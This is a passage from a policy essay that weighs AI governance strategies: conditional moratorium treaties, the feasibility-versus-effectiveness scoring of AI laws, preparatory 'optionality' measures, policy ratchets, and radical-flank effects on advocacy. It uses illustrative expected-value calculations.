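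The attraction is that people who disagree about the danger can sign the same text. Let *C* be what a pause would cost a country, *V* the cost of inspections, and *p* the chance, in that government's opinion, that the threshold will ever be crossed. An immediate moratorium costs *V* + *C*. A conditional one has an expected cost of

*V* + *pC*

Suppose a moratorium costs a government 100 (*C*), inspections cost 2 (*V*), and the government puts the probability that the trigger will be crossed (*p*) at 5 per cent. The conditional treaty then has an expected cost of 7, and the immediate one costs 102. If the government will accept a cost of up to 10, it signs only the conditional treaty. This result depends on low inspection costs. If *V* were 40, the conditional treaty would have an expected cost of 45, and the government would refuse it too. The conditional treaty includes the full cost of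 inspections because inspectors must already be at work to detect that a country has crossed the trigger.

Choosing the trigger is also difficult. Computing power is easy to define but only roughly indicates danger. Capabilities indicate it more directly, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing for them is at an early stage. Testing a finished model may also come too late, because the dangerous weights already exist and can be stolen.

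The first country to cross the threshold has the strongest reason to dispute the test, because it has probably just gained its largest advantage. Company promises have the same weakness, because each company decides for itself when its own condition has been met. Sanders's office notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they would halt or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to back this up.

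A treaty could make the pause automatic, so that stopping it would take a vote. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, United Nations sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained of a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI treaty with the same rule would start a pause unless the parties agreed that the model was safe. The leading country could not block the pause alone, so it might well refuse to sign.

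A conditional treaty is easier to agree to, but it also needs as many ratifications as any other. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve it, which is hard to achieve even when the commitment demands little.

Conditional measures may be easier to try in domestic law, where legislators have already begun proposing them. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require officials to prepare options for nationalisation in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Neither bill has passed, but both have Republican and Democratic sponsors, whereas the unconditional ban has come from the left of one party.

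## Should the most feasible strategy be preferred?

Conditional treaties and voluntary audits are easier to agree on than an immediate moratorium, but they may do less good. A simple way to compare policies is to multiply each one's chance of enactment by its benefit if it passes. Le and colleagues did this for six AI measures, taking the chances from their older simulation of politicians, companies and voters, and coding effectiveness by hand as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2.

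| Measure | Chance of enactment | Effectiveness if enacted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Disclosure of election deepfakes | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Anti-discrimination audits | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Voluntary company commitments | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Licence for frontier models | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Broad liability for AI harms | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

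On this scoring, a licence would be four times as effective as voluntary commitments, but the commitments are more than ten times as likely to happen, so they rank higher.

Changing one number can reverse that result. The licence overtakes the commitments once its chance of enactment passes about 0.21, and at 0.3 its product would be 0.24. In the simulation, the chance was far above 0.21 just after an attack on a power grid.

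The ranking also reverses if only strong measures can prevent the worst outcome. Suppose that averting a catastrophe requires a legal power to stop a dangerous model. Voluntary commitments would then not prevent the catastrophe, however many companies signed them, and even an 8 per cent chance of enacting a licensing law would be worth more.

Nobody measured the effectiveness scores, and no country has run a frontier licence long enough to show that 0.8 is right. In a related exercise, Le and colleagues randomly changed their hand-coded inputs by up to 0.2 and found that the top choice stayed the same in 89 per cent of trials. This result is reassuring about small, random errors but provides little evidence about systematic ones, such as overrating every weak measure at once.

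The scores also don't measure how bad each problem is. The robocall ban ranks first because it would deal well with scam calls, and its product is about ten times the licence's. Anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as scam calls should therefore rank the licence higher.

An advocate's choice of policy should depend on how much a campaign would change the odds. Companies have already made voluntary commitments, so campaigning for them may add little. Raising the commitments' chance from 85 to 90 per cent would add 0.01 to the expected benefit, while raising the licence's chance from 8 to 12 per cent would add 0.03.

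Redesigning the strong measure may be better than either. In another part of the simulation, phasing in a licence over three years and supporting affected workers raised the licence's overall score from 0.03 to 0.19. These scores use different inputs from the table and depend on the same kind of hand coding, but a delayed licence is still a real alternative to a promise.

### Small steps that keep choices open

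Multiplying a policy's chance of enactment by its benefit leaves out what the policy makes possible later, which can be a reason to take small steps. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate well. It assumes that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what dangers it will bring. It also assumes that some government oversight is inevitable and that competent institutions take years to build. If these assumptions hold, a government can postpone strict rules but needs to start hiring now the people who would write and enforce them.

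They propose measures including reporting duties, outside audits, whistleblower protection, government testing and better security for model weights. The "radical" part is that governments would spend almost without limit on preparation. They think the burden on companies would be tiny. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

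*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, makes a similar case for preparing to "pace" AI. Under pacing, companies would move staff and computing power from the riskiest work into safety or into spreading existing AI if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. Fist and colleagues are unsure that pacing would do more good than harm, but they argue that it will be impossible without preparation. Among other things, they want Congress to give the federal testing institute at least $84 million a year.

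The value of such an option is easy to calculate if one is willing to invent the numbers. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that advanced AI will need strict control, and that getting control in time would then be worth 100. A government with no groundwork would manage it in 20 per cent of those cases, and one with a well-staffed testing office in 50 per cent. The office is worth

0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 100 = 9

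even if its tests never prevent any harm themselves.

A first step preserves this value only if later governments can adjust it. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold. A few months after the veto, it emerged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. An agency could have updated the threshold fairly quickly, while California's legislators would have had to pass another bill.

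Some measures that look modest close off options. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so Winter and Bullock expect that a broad ban on state AI laws would be hard to reverse and that no substantial federal law would follow soon. They want Congress to settle the federal rule first and then displace only the state laws that conflict with it.

SammyDMartin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole strategies. They judge some switches between strategies to be much easier than others:

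| Starting strategy | Switch to Cooperative Development | Switch to Strategic Advantage | Switch to Global Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | – | Possible | Fairly straightforward, by tightening controls |
| Strategic Advantage | Very hard, because racing destroys trust | – | Very hard, for the same reason |
| Global Moratorium | Possible, but risks a sudden leap in AI | Seems infeasible | – |

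A pause on AI research could lead to a sudden leap in AI capabilities, because chips would keep improving in the meantime and developers could train far more powerful models as soon as the pause ended.

This is a good reason to try Cooperative Development before a race, since a government that starts with cooperation can still change its mind, but a weaker reason to try it before a moratorium. A government could in principle tighten controls later, but each year of development may leave companies richer and better able to resist. A super PAC spent heavily against Alex Bores, the author of a disclosure law, which is far less restrictive than a moratorium.

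### When small steps get in the way

Some moratorium advocates think the gradual approach has already failed. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a forum post, asks whether the industry would let any worthwhile safety policy pass if even SB 1047 provoked so much opposition. It compares a clever law under current political constraints to a spiderweb in front of a Boeing 747, and calls the search for acceptable policies "appeasement".

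Three states have since enacted frontier safety laws, so the industry does not block every policy. But none of those laws can keep a dangerous model off the market, and a moratorium advocate can reasonably argue that this was the provision that mattered.

A weak law can also make people feel safer than they are. Le and colleagues describe how this might happen with a duty to report incidents. A developer reports that its system has caused serious harm, as the law requires, but officials have no power to order a pause, so the developer leaves the system running and the harm continues. Better forms or lower reporting thresholds would only give officials more information that they can't act on. It seems plausible that alarming reports would help persuade legislators to grant the power to order a pause, but only if someone reads them and the harm is slow enough for a second law to pass in time.

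In the earlier example, the testing office was worth 9 because it raised the chance of strict control in time. If it instead reassured legislators so much that the chance fell from 20 to 10 per cent, it would be worth −3. Most of the disagreement about small steps is about whether they raise or lower this chance. The voting model gives a reason to expect them to lower it, since a modest law satisfies part of the demand for a strict one, but Pierson's theory predicts that a new office will gain supporters, which would raise it. Winter and Bullock's warning that regulation is "stickier" than people expect also applies here, since a weak audit standard could become as hard to replace as a bad strict rule.

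Small steps may also take too long. In *tlevin's shortform*, a forum discussion that began in 2024, tlevin defends a strategy called a ratchet, in which each minor win is hard to reverse and makes the next request smaller. But tlevin concedes that if there is no time to build on small wins, it is better to take "a 2% shot" at a policy that would work.

Suppose strict control takes three successive laws, each with a 50 per cent chance of passing once the one before it has passed. Given enough time, the chance that all three pass is 12.5 per cent. If the partial laws do no good by themselves, this gradual approach is still better than a single attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success, as long as the chance of having enough time is above 16 per cent. That favours the gradual approach unless one is nearly certain that the danger is imminent, though it assumes that no law is repealed before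 the last one passes.

tlevin's main example of a policy ratchet was the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order. tlevin argued that the duty had given a federal office experience and legal authority, which the government could expand instead of creating from nothing. President Trump later revoked the order. A ratchet only works if the policy is hard to reverse, and an executive order doesn't provide that protection.

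### When a partial success is worse than failure

Large demands can lead to outcomes worse than doing nothing, a risk that is left out when a policy's chance of enactment is simply multiplied by its benefit. SammyDMartin and colleagues warn that a failed moratorium could be much worse than no attempt if it slowed the most cautious developers more than everyone else.

Suppose a careful company is 12 months ahead of a reckless one in another country. A partial pause delays the careful company by 9 months and the reckless one by only 3. The lead shrinks to 6 months, which leaves less time to build defences before the reckless company catches up. The smaller lead would also weaken the position of a government relying on it under Strategic Advantage.

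A fuller calculation has to subtract this loss. If a complete moratorium has a value of 100 and a 1 per cent chance, while a leaky one has a value of −30 and a 5 per cent chance, the expected value is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. These numbers are also invented, and a slightly higher chance of a complete moratorium would make the total positive.

The warning applies to moratoriums that governments enact but fail to enforce widely. A campaign that loses in Congress doesn't slow anyone. One commenter on *Pausing AI might be good policy but it's bad politics* worries that bureaucratic rules in general would leave advanced AI to companies that ignore the law or to countries that have no such rules. A domestic licence could also have that effect, while a pause enforced by controlling advanced chips might slow the laggards as much as the leader.

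### Does asking for more help the modest proposal?

Campaigners who ask for a moratorium often hope to make lesser measures look reasonable. They usually explain this with the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can support without seeming too extreme to hold office. The window is named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton. His colleague Joseph Lehman, who developed the idea, thought that politicians mostly detect where the window is and follow it, so others have to move it.

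Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks the Overton window has already moved a long way. *Overton window shift amnesia* recalls that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used to say that the government should let the private sector "cook". He later shared an article arguing that AI development should stop at once if the industry's own warnings were true, and commented "Yes". Sacks may have changed his mind, but he could equally have been challenging executives who issue such warnings and keep building. Elmore expects a pause to "feel impossible until it feels inevitable". Many successful campaigns look that way in retrospect, but plenty of other ideas that felt impossible never succeeded.

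tlevin doubts that extreme proposals widen the window. Busy policymakers rely on quick signals of credibility, so a proposal that sounds absurd may discredit everyone associated with it. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. tlevin reports often hearing "bombing datacenters" in Washington as an example of an extreme idea. Sometimes it seemed to make milder proposals look sensible, and sometimes people cited it as a reason not to listen to the movement. Often they took it as a sign that its members were socially clumsy and didn't understand politics.

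Another participant in the discussion had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. None complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. They disliked people who wasted their time or didn't understand which committee had to approve what. This evidence is informal, and policymakers may be too polite to say that radical ideas annoy them, but it suggests that competence matters at least as much as moderation.

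Researchers have tested the question more carefully on other movements. A "radical flank" is a group that is more extreme than others in the same movement, in its aims or its methods. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Each participant read about one group and then about a second, moderate group. The experiments varied the first group's agenda (moderate or radical) and tactics (peaceful or radical), while the description of the second group stayed the same.

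In the climate experiment, the radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. The table shows how support for the moderate group changed. The two experiments used different scales.

| Change in the other group | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful tactics become radical | 5.01 to 5.25 | 69.3 to 73.2 |
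| Moderate agenda becomes radical, with peaceful tactics | 4.90 to 5.12 | 68.4 to 70.2 |

Radical tactics made the moderate group more popular in both experiments, but the effect was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. The radical group lost support because of both its tactics and its agenda.

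Campaigns for an AI moratorium mostly combine a radical agenda with peaceful tactics, so the most relevant results come from the half of participants who read about peaceful tactics. Among them, a radical agenda went with slightly higher support for the moderate group in both experiments. But among participants who read about radical tactics, it went with slightly lower support. Overall, agenda had no significant effect, so these results give little reason to think that demanding a moratorium makes audits more or less popular.

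The design may also exaggerate the benefit of radical tactics. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easy to notice, and no opponent claimed that the groups were the same. In Washington, an opponent of an audit bill would have good reason to make that claim.

Other studies have had mixed results. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The Activist's Dilemma* found that extreme protests reduce popular support for movements. But a researcher writing in Big Issue reports that people who were aware of a protest by Just Stop Oil, a disruptive British climate group, became more likely to support Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* describes two other experiments in which the presence of radicals raised support for moderates in the first but not the second.

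*They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support when they distanced themselves from radicals. An AI group that wants audits might therefore benefit from saying plainly that it doesn't want a moratorium. That could help the audit bill but make the moratorium look more isolated, so groups seeking audits and groups seeking a moratorium may not help each other as much as they hope.

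All of these studies measured what the public thought of activists. No experiment has tested whether legislators respond differently to an AI audit bill after hearing a demand for a moratorium.

### Forecasts that advocates help to fulfil

Judging a policy infeasible can make it so. Suppose a treaty has a 1 per cent chance if 5 groups campaign for it and a 10 per cent chance if 50 do, and that each group will join only if it expects at least a 5 per cent chance. If the groups expect a 1 per cent chance, few will join and they will be right, but if they expect a 10 per cent chance, all 50 will join and they will also be right.

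This can happen only when advocates supply something that nobody else will. Research on verification is probably the clearest case in AI policy. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. A funder who considers a treaty infeasible has little reason to pay for more research, and without better verification a treaty remains infeasible. Drafting proposals in advance is similar, because a policy window may close before anyone can write one from scratch.

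Effort matters much less when someone with a veto has already decided against the policy. Baumgartner and colleagues found that money and other resources did little to explain which lobbying efforts succeeded. So ten times as many campaigners might raise a policy's chance of enactment by much less than assumed in the example.

Opponents also have a motive to call a policy unrealistic, since persuading its supporters to give up is easier than defeating them. They may still be right, but their motive is a reason to check the evidence. Sincere judgements can be mistaken too. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock wrote that a moratorium on data centre construction had "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future" in the United States or Europe. At national level they have been right so far. But in November American voters approved dozens of local restrictions, after residents who opposed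 nearby projects turned to a level of government where they could win.

Forecasters could make the circularity easier to see by estimating each policy's chance of enactment twice, once for the present level of effort and once for a much larger campaign. If both estimates are close to zero, as they may be for a treaty with inspections while Trump is president, more campaigning will probably achieve little before 2029. If the second is much higher, the policy looks infeasible partly because so few people are trying to get it enacted.
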